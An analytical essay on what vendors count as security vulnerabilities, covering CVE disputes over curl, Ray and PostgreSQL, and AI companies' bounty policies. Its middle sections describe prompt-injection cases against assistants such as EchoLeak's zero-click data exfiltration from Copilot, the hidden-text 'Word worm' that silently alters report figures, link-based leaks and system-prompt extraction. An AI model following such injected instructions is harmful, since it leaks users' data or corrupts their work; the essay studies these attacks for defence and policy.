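These two outcomes are hard to reconcile. If Anyscale's security model determines what counts as a vulnerability, the 2023 entry should have been withdrawn too; otherwise, the unsafe default should have been judged on its merits. The overlap between the entries was a better reason to withdraw the newer one. Under the present rules, which do not apply retroactively, authorities should count a default that allows direct exploitation as a vulnerability. Ray's default arguably qualifies, but it arguably also falls under the exception for well-documented, widely known defaults.

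### Bugs that their makers don't call vulnerabilities

Conversely, software sometimes fails to work as designed, but its maker denies that it is vulnerable. This happened with curl, a data transfer tool and library with around thirty billion installations. When curl connects to a website, it checks that the site's certificate matches the site's name. A "wildcard" certificate covers many names under one domain, and curl violated the specification by accepting such a certificate for a name that began with a dot.

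In *a CVE dispute* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, explains why the project fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to issue a CVE. Names that begin with a dot are illegal in the Internet's naming system, so they normally don't resolve to an address. An attacker would have to get the victim to use such a name, make it resolve, and run an impostor site with a suitable certificate. Stenberg's team classes such a risk as "lower than LOW". The reporter appealed, and MITRE sided with curl in June 2026. MITRE repeated the argument that the attack needed a local attacker who already had privileges, which is closer to Chen's comparison than to Stenberg's argument about improbability.

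Stenberg also objects that each CVE creates work for security teams around the world, because the software is so widely installed. That is a sensible reason not to publish entries for trivial bugs, but it doesn't show that a bug is harmless.

Stenberg had less success with an older entry, CVE-2020-19909. It described an integer overflow in curl, an error that occurs when a number is too large for the space a program has set aside for it. He asked MITRE to reject the entry, arguing that the bug was not a security problem. According to his account on daniel.haxx.se, MITRE refused because the error could make curl repeat network requests far more often than the user had asked, and so overload a service.

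A third bug was in a small JavaScript library called ip, which tells programs whether a network address is public or private. A web service might use the answer to block a stranger's request for something on its internal network. According to JFrog's *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability?* (2026), a researcher obtained a CVE with a critical rating after finding that the library got some addresses wrong. The maintainer called the security impact "rather dubious". He argued that programs would usually get addresses from the operating system and rarely pass the library one typed by a stranger.

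Others on GitHub confronted him with scenarios in which the bug could do real harm and examples of software it left exposed. He asked for the entry to be disputed and archived the project, which freezes its code. JFrog leaves open whether libraries or the developers who use them should be responsible for checking input. Defnull, a maintainer, argues in *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* that code written for trusted input can't be expected to detect malicious input. That is persuasive for a function that formats a trusted address, but less so for one that sorts public addresses from private ones, because programs most need that check when they don't trust the address.

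### How the CVE Program handles disputes

According to NVD, the "disputed" tag means that the vendor or another authoritative party challenges the vulnerability's validity. The entry stays in the catalogue, and whoever adds the tag must explain the disagreement there. Rejecting an entry goes further and withdraws the claim that a vulnerability exists. MITRE says disputes arise more often after an entry is public than before.

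The leading example in the CVE Program's 2022 dispute policy was a case in which a researcher reports a vulnerability, the developer believes that the technology is behaving as intended, and there isn't enough evidence to prove either of them right. The developer may then dispute the entry. The program added that a patch doesn't prove that a vulnerability exists. This protection is useful because developers might otherwise avoid improving a design for fear of seeming to admit a flaw. The current rules protect them less when they change defaults. If a supplier changes a default to address a vulnerability, authorities should agree that the vulnerability existed. Anyscale may therefore weaken its case if it makes tokens compulsory, unless it presents the change purely as defence in depth.

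Under the 2022 policy, a dispute went first to the authority responsible for the entry. The losing side could appeal to a Root, then to a top-level Root such as MITRE, and finally to the Council of Roots, which could decline to hear the case. Each level had three business days to acknowledge the dispute and five more to decide it, with extensions. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025) reports that the program revised the policy in July 2025, after many people had called the process a "black box". The curl dispute came after that revision and still took four and a half months. Stenberg says MITRE asked his team for its reasons again in May and in June, and he sent much the same answer each time.

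Vendors don't always have the final say on whether an issue is a vulnerability. The CVE Board (2026), which oversees the program, discussed a case in which a vendor did not consider a reported issue to be one, but another authority took the researcher's side and eventually published the entry itself. Some participants said that such decisions can be complex and ambiguous, especially where the guidance doesn't clearly cover the situation.

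In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a member of the board, counted how often entries are disputed. Of roughly 40,000 entries numbered for 2025, 120 were under dispute in early January 2026, and another 18 had been rejected after a dispute. He concluded that a disputed tag doesn't mean an entry will be rejected. The figures for 2023 are similar, but among the 2024 entries, 105 were still disputed and 82 had been rejected after a dispute, so a challenge to one of those had a fair chance of removing it. Beardsley regards 2024 as the outlier and says he doesn't know why disputes are so rare. The process might be too much trouble for most people, or most entries might be sound.

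MITRE sometimes prefers the "disputed" tag because rejecting an entry would prolong the argument. When curl's developers wanted another entry removed, Stenberg learned that MITRE thought the reporter would probably dispute the rejection, which would confuse the public. Members of the CVE Board (2025) have discussed how to handle entries that stay disputed permanently. Some suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final decision. Others preferred to show both sides and let readers decide based on how they use the product.

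Showing both sides of a dispute makes sense when the behaviour is designed. Whether COPY PROGRAM endangers a company depends on whether its applications log in as superusers, which no panel could know. But the approach only works if readers are told about the disagreement. The scanner report that Rajwade copied to the PostgreSQL developers gave the 9.8 rating and didn't mention any dispute.

### Five tests

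These cases suggest five questions about designed behaviour. Does the attacker gain something new? Is the default safe? Is the behaviour documented where the people who need to know will see it? Do features that are harmless alone become harmful together? Are attackers exploiting the behaviour?

| Case | New power for the attacker | Safe default | Documented where users look | Harmful combination | Exploited in practice |
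|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL's COPY PROGRAM | No, a superuser already has it | Mostly: on, but restricted to superusers and one role | Partly: on the COPY page, but not explicitly on the page for creating users | Yes, with an application that logs in as superuser | Hagander cited no attacks but said many installations were unsafe |
| Ray's job interface | Yes, for anyone who can reach it | No, authentication was absent and later optional | Yes, but many customers exposed it anyway | Yes, with a network open to strangers | Yes, according to Oligo |
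| ip's address check | Yes, if a program uses it to screen a stranger's address | No setting is involved | The end users of a program rarely see a library's manual | Yes, with the program's own filter | Critics named exposed software, not attacks |
| curl's certificate check | Very little, since the attacker needs local privileges | Yes, the names normally lead nowhere | No, it was a mistake | Yes, but only with several unlikely conditions | Stenberg thought it too unlikely to happen |

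The tests conflict most over Ray, where the attacker's gain, the default and the record of exploitation all suggest a vulnerability, and only the documentation supports Anyscale. If documentation could outweigh the rest, a maker could excuse almost any design by describing it. A default deserves more weight than a warning because it also affects people who never read the warning. Documentation counts for more when somebody has to take a deliberate step, such as making an application a superuser, and sees the warning while doing so.

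PostgreSQL's COPY PROGRAM gives a superuser nothing new, but an attacker who takes over a careless application with superuser rights gains full control of the operating system account that runs the server. That gain suggests a vulnerability in PostgreSQL. However, the administrator created the harmful combination by giving the application more power than it needed, so Hagander reasonably places the vulnerability in the installation. His argument would be weaker if PostgreSQL's own tools required this arrangement, which is why Banck's comment mattered.

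The combination test is of little use on its own, because nearly every serious attack uses several features together. The curl bug, for example, would have needed a long chain of them. It matters more who combines the features. The maker is in the best position to foresee the result if an ordinary user would combine them through normal use, but has a stronger excuse if the attacker must first persuade someone to build an unusual system.

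Exploitation is the easiest of the five to observe but also the easiest to misread, because criminals can exploit things that aren't bugs, such as stolen passwords. Widespread attacks are good evidence that an assumption in the threat model is false, as happened with Ray, and a strong reason to change the product even if the maker never broke its own rules. A lack of attacks proves less, since a new feature may not have attracted attackers yet.

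### Abuse risk as a third category

Google does not have to class a harmful feature as either a bug or designed behaviour, because its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also recognise abuse risks. The rules define an abuse risk as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Such risks arise when a product lacks sufficient safeguards against misuse. Google distinguishes them from security vulnerabilities, which involve a loophole that needs fixing. An abuse risk is often inherent in the feature, so the usual remedy is to keep the feature and add protections against large-scale exploitation.

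One of Google's examples is a social network that lets people import their contacts to see which friends use the app. The feature is useful and each lookup works as intended, but without a limit on lookups, a spammer can upload millions of addresses and learn which ones belong to real users. A quota solves most of the problem without affecting ordinary users. The other example is fake reviews on Google Maps. A report of a way to post enough of them to change a business's rating without detection qualifies for a reward, but a report that a particular business seems to have fake ratings does not.

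Google sets rewards according to how likely the abuse is and how much damage it would do. As of March 2025, rewards ranged from $100 to $13,337, and the least serious reports earned only a public credit. To judge damage, Google considers factors such as financial loss, privacy violations and the number of users at risk. To judge likelihood, it considers what the attacker needs beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and whether the victim would notice. Such a prerequisite might rule out a vulnerability under Chen's comparison of the attacker's powers before and after an attack, but Google only lowers the reward. Chen's comparison also leaves out whether the victim would notice.

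Google warns that reports of abuse may take longer to assess, because its staff have to examine existing defences and consider what would motivate a real attacker. The results are also less predictable than checking a list of boundaries, because people can disagree about how likely abuse is. The category's name isn't entirely settled either, since Google contrasts abuse risks with vulnerabilities and then calls them "abuse-related vulnerabilities" on the same page.

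The concept of abuse risk suits a service that its maker runs. Google can count contact lookups, notice a sudden rise and change the limit overnight for everyone. Anyscale has no such control over a copy of Ray on a customer's machines, and PostgreSQL's developers can't see which applications log in as superusers. Most safeguards for such software have to be in the product when it ships, so its defaults matter more. The emphasis on scale also suits spam better than harm to one person. If a feature let a stranger delete a bookkeeper's entire client list, its first use would do serious damage that a quota wouldn't prevent.

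## Which failures of AI assistants do companies treat as security flaws?

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied AI companies' reporting policies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, whose title comes from a remark by Google. They merged lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a market research firm, into a list of 264 companies, from developers of large models to sellers of data analysis tools. They then searched bug bounty platforms, search engines and each company's website for its policy.

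They found no public way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The researchers counted how often those 48 accepted or excluded each kind of failure:

| Failure | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
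| Copying a model by questioning it (model extraction) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's summary gives 17% for hallucination, but one in seven is 14%. All of these percentages are based on small counts. The 71% for prompt injection comes from fourteen mentions, and most of the 264 companies have published nothing on the subject, so it doesn't show that most AI companies accept such reports. The researchers also list prompt injection as a single category, although companies treat text written by the user very differently from text written by a stranger.

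Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles. They call 46 proactive because these companies explain which AI reports they want or at least where to send them. Another 115 are silent about AI, and 103 are restrictive. The last label is a little harsh, because only seven of the restrictive companies refuse AI reports outright. The other 96 have no reporting channel, and many of them may just be young. Silent companies don't necessarily refuse AI reports either. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had no rule about AI vulnerabilities but still fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

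### A stranger's words

Companies are most willing to accept a report when text from a third party makes an assistant act against its user's interests. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical, its highest severity, if it lets an attacker take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything. If the victim has to click one or more times, the rating drops to Important.

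Microsoft counts an indirect prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user didn't intend. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* explains that the whole reason for giving a model any text is to influence its output, so a change in the output isn't enough by itself. If a stranger's file gets the bookkeeper's assistant to summarise it in flattering terms, the injection has worked, but Microsoft would probably not count it as a vulnerability.

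Google launched a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, moving AI reports out of its abuse programme. By then it had paid over $430,000 for AI-related issues, according to Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier*. SecurityWeek reports that the new programme covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, or persistently manipulate the victim's AI environment. OpenAI had long excluded most problems with its models from its bug bounty, but in March 2026 it opened a second bounty for safety and abuse problems. The new bounty covers reports that an attacker's text can reliably hijack a victim's agent and make it leak information or do something harmful, even if the flaw doesn't meet the company's criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026).

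Chrome's developers apply similar rules to the AI features in the browser. They expect the content of a web page to influence an assistant that reads it, and they don't regard control over the assistant's output as a security issue unless someone can show further harm to a user. This holds even for text that the user can't see. They say that Chrome may remove or play down invisible content, but that it can't catch all of it, so missing some is not a vulnerability. Injections that leak information or cause unintended actions may count as vulnerabilities.

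Microsoft and Chrome's developers seem to disagree about malicious links offered by an assistant. Suppose a web page induces an assistant to offer the bookkeeper a link whose address contains part of her client list, so that clicking it sends those names to a stranger. Microsoft describes this as a leak even though she has to click, and would presumably rate it Important under its severity table. Chromium's developers answer that web pages can already show people links, so getting someone to follow one through an AI feature "does not add a new attack surface". They do limit where such links can lead and require the user to act before Chrome follows one. But a page can only put information it already has into its own link, whereas an assistant may have just read the bookkeeper's email, so its link could give the stranger data that the page could not.

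Companies that accept injection reports may pay less for them than for older kinds of flaw. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* lists a maximum award of $8,000 for the category that includes prompt injection and $30,000 for code injection. A report that fits several categories earns the highest of their awards. Microsoft isn't typical, because nine of the 13 companies that Piao and colleagues found with separate prices for AI flaws paid more for them than for most conventional flaws of similar severity.

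### The user's own words

Most companies exclude jailbreaks, and Google has explained its reasons in the most detail. Brown and Jaycox (2024) write in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. Finally, there may be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, so preventing them all could be infeasible. Brown and Jaycox add that jailbreaks still have "real, negative effects", and Google planned to give some researchers grants to study them.

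The risk of harm to other people weakens the argument about the user's own session. A forbidden answer appears only on the screen of the person who asked for it, but it could help that person make a weapon. OpenAI leaves jailbreaks out of its public programme, giving the example of getting a model to use rude language. But it in effect concedes that some answers can endanger others, because it periodically runs private bounties for particular harms, including biological ones.

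Anthropic has gone further than most companies. Piao and colleagues quote its policy, under which it "actively seek[s] any reports on model safety concerns", and say it expanded its bounty programme because it believes safeguards will improve with time and attention. Google's second and third reasons are about the difficulty of running a bounty, which a company can accept if it is willing to judge novelty case by case.

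Chrome's developers say the guardrails on AI output are not a security boundary, so a user's prompt doesn't expose a vulnerability just because it gets an inappropriate answer. They recommend using the thumbs-down button for such answers. Microsoft accepts reports of harmful content through its security portal and decides whether each is in scope for investigation, but it gives them no severity rating and its Copilot bounty typically doesn't pay for them.

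Chromium's developers trust text that a user pastes as if the user had written it. If a website tricks someone into copying a malicious prompt and pasting it into an AI feature, they don't consider that a breach of a security boundary, because many people copy and paste text in Chrome. But that could also be a reason to treat the trick as a security flaw, since a trick is more dangerous when it looks like something people do every day. Chrome already makes some effort to stop people from pasting scripts into the address bar for this reason.

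If a bookkeeper's AI assistant in Chrome reads a hostile paragraph on a web page and leaks her client list, Chrome's developers may accept a report of a security flaw. They won't accept one if she pasted the paragraph in herself, even though the same person wrote it and the same data leaked. This rule is easy to apply, and the browser can't detect why she pasted the text. But the rule treats her as the author of an instruction that she may not have read.

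### Whose loss counts

Microsoft's bounty generally excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. For example, someone who tricks an assistant into showing them their own files has gained nothing. Raymond Chen applies the same reasoning to Windows.

The companies also treat some losses of their own as security flaws. Microsoft rates the theft of a confidential model as Critical, the same rating it gives to stealing a customer's data without a click. OpenAI accepts reports of outputs that reveal proprietary information about its models' reasoning, and Google's programme covers the theft of a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. In these cases the attacker may well be an ordinary user typing into their own session, and no other user needs to lose anything, so the companies evidently don't apply the "own session" argument to their own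 losses.

These programmes give the least protection to people outside the conversation. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents and found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents involving companies in their sample, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overstates the share of misinformation and omits data thefts that received little publicity, but even a fair amount of bias would not account for a gap this large.

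In defence of the companies, the researchers note that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in abusive messages. The analogy is limited because a spell-checker doesn't write the message. A better defence is that a security team is the wrong group to handle a biased answer, since it can fix a data leak but usually can't retrain a model. That would justify sending the report to another team, as some companies do. The researchers describe eight companies as offering only a "back channel" for AI issues, and those companies pay nothing for reports sent there.

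### Can the company reproduce the failure and fix it?

Conventional bugs usually recur when someone repeats the same steps, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and its developers may change it between the report and the test. Brown and Jaycox complain that when a reported failure doesn't appear, staff can't tell whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the failure happens about once in a hundred tries. Even so, Google received more than 140 reports in the first year of its rewards for AI bugs, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, close to the rate across Google's other programmes.

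OpenAI requires a researcher who reports that a stranger's text can hijack an agent to show that the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. The rule spares staff from investigating flukes, but it measures danger poorly because an attacker can try more than once. If an injection succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works only 10% of the time would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An attacker who sent it once to each of a thousand people would expect about a hundred victims. OpenAI could instead have asked for a record of many trials, which would distinguish a rare but real failure from a fluke.

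Companies also consider whether they can fix the failure. Before OpenAI opened its safety programme, it argued that problems with models are a poor fit for bug bounties because they are not standalone vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. It still applies part of that reasoning to flaws outside its listed categories, for which it may pay if there is a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It doesn't state the second condition for attacks that hijack a victim's agent, so it has apparently decided that this harm matters even when there is no discrete fix.

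The lack of a fix is one of the less common reasons companies give for excluding a failure. Piao and colleagues found that eight companies cited insufficient impact, seven said the behaviour was to be expected from a model, five cited poor reproducibility and two said they couldn't patch it. It is to the companies' credit that so few gave the last reason, because the existence of a fix affects whether a bounty is good value but not whether users are exposed.

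### EchoLeak, which Microsoft accepted

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. In 2025 the security firm Aim Labs found that an outsider could get it to send out sensitive data from a victim's session without the victim clicking on anything. The flaw, named EchoLeak, received the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Aim Labs called it an "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that untrusted content had led the model to cross a trust boundary and leak internal data.

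EchoLeak meets every condition that the companies set. It let a stranger take another user's confidential data. *EchoLeak* (2025) reports that the attack got past a filter meant to detect injections and another protection meant to remove unsafe links, then sent the data out through a Microsoft domain that the browser had permission to contact. Microsoft could repair these specific defences without teaching the model to ignore every hostile instruction.

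Closing one route has not ended this kind of attack. In 2026 Microsoft fixed another chain of flaws in Copilot, called SearchLeak, and UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* argued that each new guardrail treats a symptom without fixing the underlying problem. In December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more similar methods, together named ReLeak.

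Microsoft accepts these as security flaws but doesn't always offer a bounty for them. Its standing Copilot bounty covers the consumer versions, which researchers must test with personal accounts. A separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026 and was open only to participants in a hacking event. Microsoft says that reports outside a particular programme may still qualify under its standard award policy.

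### Four Copilot reports that Microsoft declined

In January 2026 John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, went public with four findings about Copilot that Microsoft had rejected. TecnetOne, a technology company with a security blog, describes them as direct and indirect prompt injections that exposed the system prompt, a way to get forbidden file types past Copilot's upload filter, and a way to run commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment. The system prompt is the standing instructions a company gives its model before the user types anything.

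Microsoft replied that these behaviours crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave nobody unauthorised data or extra privileges. Russell countered that Anthropic's assistant, Claude, had refused the same inputs. He concluded that the problem was how Microsoft checked Copilot's inputs, not an unavoidable limit of language models. Other commentators argued that the problem was unavoidable because language models still can't reliably separate instructions from data.

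Russell's comparison is a good answer to those commentators, because if one assistant refuses an input, accepting it isn't inevitable. A few refusals don't show that Claude would withstand a determined attacker, though. The comparison also shows only that Copilot could have been stricter, which doesn't address Microsoft's stated reasons. Those were about who had been harmed, not whether the failure was inevitable.

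By Microsoft's own criteria, the individual findings mostly support its position. Copilot's Linux environment presumably exists so that the assistant can run code there, and running commands in it is much less serious than escaping it or reaching another customer's data. The upload filter resembles the defence-in-depth features in Windows. TecnetOne says Copilot blocks certain files for security reasons, so a bypass defeats the filter's purpose, but Microsoft never promised that the filter could not be bypassed.

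Microsoft never treats the extraction of a system prompt as a vulnerability. When Google (2023) first published rules for AI reports, it accepted prompt extraction only if the prompt contained sensitive information. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, takes a position much the same as Google's, according to TecnetOne. Google's policy is better because most system prompts contain nothing that would hurt anyone if revealed, but a careless developer might put a password in one or rely on its secrecy to enforce a rule.

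The finding about indirect injection is the one I would hesitate over if the choice were Microsoft's.

 

The demonstration showed that a stranger's document could steer Copilot, even though it took nothing of value. Microsoft's rule requires the researcher to find the rest of the attack, including a way to get data out, before the report counts. This keeps out trivial reports, but it also means Microsoft may not act on a weakness until somebody has built a more dangerous demonstration of it.

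About a week after Russell's disclosure, Microsoft patched a different Copilot attack, called Reprompt. According to HackingPassion, a security blog, one click was enough for an attacker to start extracting a victim's conversation history, recently opened files and other data. Reprompt put someone other than the attacker at risk, so Microsoft's decision to patch it is consistent with its decision on Russell's disclosure.

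### Antigravity's known issues

Google's Antigravity is a programming tool in which AI agents write and run code. Google listed leaks of users' data from the tool as known issues and said it was working on fixes. This listing made further reports of the leaks ineligible for a reward.

Google made this exclusion because it already had the information that a bounty would buy. The type of harm was not the reason, since Google's AI programme was set up to reward reports of AI leaking a user's sensitive information without approval, among other failures. Microsoft's Copilot bounty similarly excludes publicly known flaws and whole patterns of vulnerability for which the company is "actively investigating broad mitigations".

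Refusing to pay twice for the same discovery is reasonable. Excluding a whole pattern is riskier because researchers have less reason to look for variants, and a variant might get past the fix that the company is preparing. A Project Zero researcher kept quiet about a weakness in UAC for years because Microsoft had excluded that kind of report.

A known issue also differs from designed behaviour, and Google accepted that the leaks needed fixing when it promised fixes. Programmers using Antigravity needed to know about the leaks more than bounty hunters did, but they are less likely to read a list of what a reward programme excludes.

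### An inherent limit or a broken promise?

Much of the disagreement over these cases is about whether prompt injection is a flaw at all. On one view, it is a property of language models, which take in instructions and data as the same stream of text. Microsoft calls indirect injection "an inherent risk" of the way modern models work. If that is right, a report that a model followed a hidden instruction only describes how such models are known to behave.

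The other view is that only the security property that failed matters, not the mechanism. Piao and colleagues illustrate it with SQL injection, an old attack in which a website mistakes a visitor's text for a command to its database. If customers' data leaks, they argue, the company should pay to fix the problem whether the attacker used SQL or a prompt. Their data suggest that companies find this natural. When companies described AI vulnerabilities by the security goal at stake, such as protecting data or preventing unauthorised actions, they accepted them in 29 of 32 mentions.

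The two views are compatible, and Microsoft holds both. It assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to design its products so that a successful one does no damage. Some of its defences are probabilistic, such as marking a stranger's text so that the model is less likely to follow instructions in it. Others are deterministic and block a particular attack whatever the model does. When the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could leak data through the address of an image, Microsoft blocked that route, although the model could still follow injected instructions.

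Chrome's developers did much the same after Spectre, when they separated websites from one another because they couldn't repair the processors. An inherent weakness in one component is therefore a reason to build the security boundary elsewhere, and it excuses the lack of a boundary only if there is nowhere else to build one.

Some failures may have no simple fix. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, describes a Word document with hidden text that gets Copilot to change the numbers in a report without telling the user. Copilot also copies the hidden text into the report, so the attack can spread to anything Copilot later writes from it. Microsoft issued two fixes, but neither closed the underlying flaw. Blocking the routes through which data can leak wouldn't stop this attack, because the damage is in the report itself. Copilot has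 to let the source document influence the report, and no simple rule separates the figures it should copy from the instructions it should ignore.

The bookkeeper who sends a client the wrong figures has lost the integrity of her data, which security engineers have always tried to protect. This should count as a vulnerability even though it is hard to fix. The difficulty affects what Microsoft should promise beforehand and whether Copilot should work on a stranger's document without showing her what it changed.

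When Microsoft can neither detect an attack well enough nor block its effects, it relies on the user's explicit consent. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft considers this a very effective protection against leaks and unintended actions, though less convenient. How well it works also depends on how well the user understands what they are approving.

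## What does agreeing to an instruction authorise?

Makers of AI assistants rely on the user's approval when they can't block an attack by other means, so somebody has to decide what an approval covers. Lawyers and philosophers worked on this question long before AI assistants existed, mostly by studying people who act on someone else's behalf. Suppose the bookkeeper is self-employed, and she hands her clerk an office supplier's invoice for $1,200 and tells him to pay it.

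The act she has named is sending $1,200 to the supplier. To do that, the clerk must use means she didn't mention: logging in to her bank, drawing on her business account and perhaps accepting a small transfer fee. The payment also has side effects that either of them could foresee. Her balance will fall, and if it was already low, tomorrow's rent payment may fail. A third party may also change what the clerk does. Suppose that before he pays, he gets an email that seems to come from the supplier and gives new bank details. If he uses them, the money goes to a thief.

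Almost everyone would say she authorised the login but not the theft, even though the thief got the money through a payment she had ordered. People would disagree more about the failed rent payment.

### What the clerk may do

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is an influential summary of the American rules. Lawyers call the person who gives instructions the principal and the person who carries them out the agent. Because "agent" also means a kind of AI assistant, the principal is "the bookkeeper" here and the agent is "the clerk".

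Under section 2.01, the clerk has actual authority to do something if, when he does it, he reasonably believes from what the bookkeeper has said or done that she wants him to do it. Under section 2.02, that authority covers whatever her words and conduct designate or imply, along with acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The standard is the clerk's reasonable understanding of her words and aims when he decides what to do, so her private wishes don't settle the matter.

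Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, illustrates the rule with a request to repair brakes. The mechanic doesn't need separate permission to turn a half-inch socket anticlockwise, and the request clearly doesn't authorise setting up a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Ordering parts falls in between, because it spends the owner's money. A mechanic could reasonably assume the owner wants ordinary brake pads, but should probably call before ordering an expensive set.

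The clerk is in a similar position. He can accept a two-dollar transfer fee without asking. But if the account is empty, he shouldn't take out a loan in the bookkeeper's name, even if that is the only way to pay the invoice today. "Necessary" therefore has a narrower meaning in agency law than in logic, because the clerk must also have good reason to think the bookkeeper would want him to take the step. The less specific the instruction, the more he has to rely on his own judgement, and AI assistants have the same problem with vague requests.

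The same test applies to the rent. If the clerk knows that the rent is due tomorrow and that there isn't enough money for both payments, he has little reason to believe the bookkeeper wants the supplier paid first, so he should ask her. If he has no reason to know about the rent, he has authority to pay the supplier, and she has to deal with her landlord about the unpaid rent.

In the case of the altered bank details, the clerk may have had actual authority to make the transfer if the email was convincing and he made every check she would expect of him, because he reasonably believed that she wanted it. If she had told him to phone suppliers before accepting new bank details and he didn't, he had no such authority. Either way, the answer mainly determines which of them is to blame, and it gives the thief no right to the money. Someone who argues that a user accepted a loss because the assistant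 was authorised to make the payment mistakes the user's relationship with the assistant for her relationship with the thief.

### What outsiders may rely on

Apparent authority protects people outside the relationship. Suppose the bookkeeper has let the clerk place all her orders for years, but has privately told him not to spend more than $500 without asking. He orders $900 of furniture. He has no actual authority to spend that much, but the supplier reasonably believes he does because of the role the bookkeeper has given him. The bookkeeper therefore has to pay, though she may have a claim against the clerk.

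This makes sense because an agent is often the principal's "interface" with other people, as Kleinberger's agency textbook (2011) puts it. The supplier can't see a private spending limit that the bookkeeper could easily have announced.

This rule doesn't help the thief, because apparent authority must come from something the supposed principal did, and the supplier did nothing to suggest that the thief could collect its money. The supplier can therefore normally still demand its $1,200, although a court might consider whether the supplier's own carelessness had helped the thief.

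According to Kleinberger, a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, even when it acts as an intermediary. The rules about the clerk therefore apply to AI assistants only by analogy. The analogy helps establish what an instruction covers, but it is less helpful for deciding who is responsible for a mistake. The bookkeeper can dismiss or sue a clerk who ignores an obvious warning sign, but she can't sue a program, so she must bear the loss or try to recover it from the program's maker or the thief.

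### Why consent doesn't spread

Philosophers ask more generally what one person permits another to do by consenting. Such consent releases people from duties, as Dougherty explains in the encyclopedia article *Consent* (2021). The clerk normally has a duty not to move the bookkeeper's money, and her instruction releases him from it for this payment. Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent* (2021) defines scope as the range of actions that someone permits by giving consent.

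Someone who consents to an act doesn't necessarily consent to everything the act entails. Suppose a bookkeeper agrees to pay a $1,200 invoice that includes $300 for a chair that never arrived. Paying the invoice in full entails paying for the missing chair, but she thinks the chair is in the next room, so she hasn't agreed to pay for a missing chair and can demand her $300 back. The same is true of what an act causes. If paying the invoice makes her rent payment fail, it doesn't follow that she agreed to pay her landlord late.

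The bookkeeper's consent must still cover some things she didn't mention, or it would be useless. If she complained that the clerk had logged in to her bank, he could answer that they both knew he couldn't do what she asked any other way. That answer wouldn't help him if he had taken her personal bank card from her handbag because the business account was empty. *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa, 2022) describes consent as giving permission or waiving a right. On that description, the clerk would be wrong to take the card because the bookkeeper waived a right over her business account but kept her rights over her handbag and her personal money.

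### Intention, communication and evidence

Suppose a clerk has two invoices from the same supplier, one from March and one from April. The bookkeeper tells him to "pay the supplier's invoice", meaning March's. He pays April's, which is due today. His mistake is reasonable, but did he have her permission?

On one account, the scope of her consent depends on what she intended to permit. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, argue that consent is an attitude and need not be communicated. If that attitude also determines the scope of consent, the clerk had no permission to pay the April invoice, though nobody should blame him for paying it. The main argument for this account appeals to autonomy, on the grounds that the money is hers and so her will should decide what happens to it.

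But if permission depends on her private intention, the clerk can't always tell whether he has it. The account also gives a strange result if he pays himself a bonus without asking and she had already privately decided to let him. He would have had her permission, even though he didn't know it and was behaving like a thief.

Another account requires successful communication, so the clerk has permission only for what she meant to convey and he understood. In the case of the two invoices, he seems to have permission to pay neither, because she didn't mean April's and he didn't understand that she meant March's. The account also implies that if she leaves him a note asking him to pay the March invoice, she hasn't consented until he reads it. Dougherty finds this kind of result counterintuitive and rejects the account.

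Dougherty instead holds that consent is behaviour that expresses a person's will about how someone else may act. The scope of the consent depends on the evidence about how to interpret that behaviour. Here the evidence might include her words, the due dates and her habit of paying bills on the last possible day, which together could show that she permitted the clerk to pay the April invoice. But if she had circled the March invoice in red and he hadn't looked, the evidence would support March, whatever he believed.

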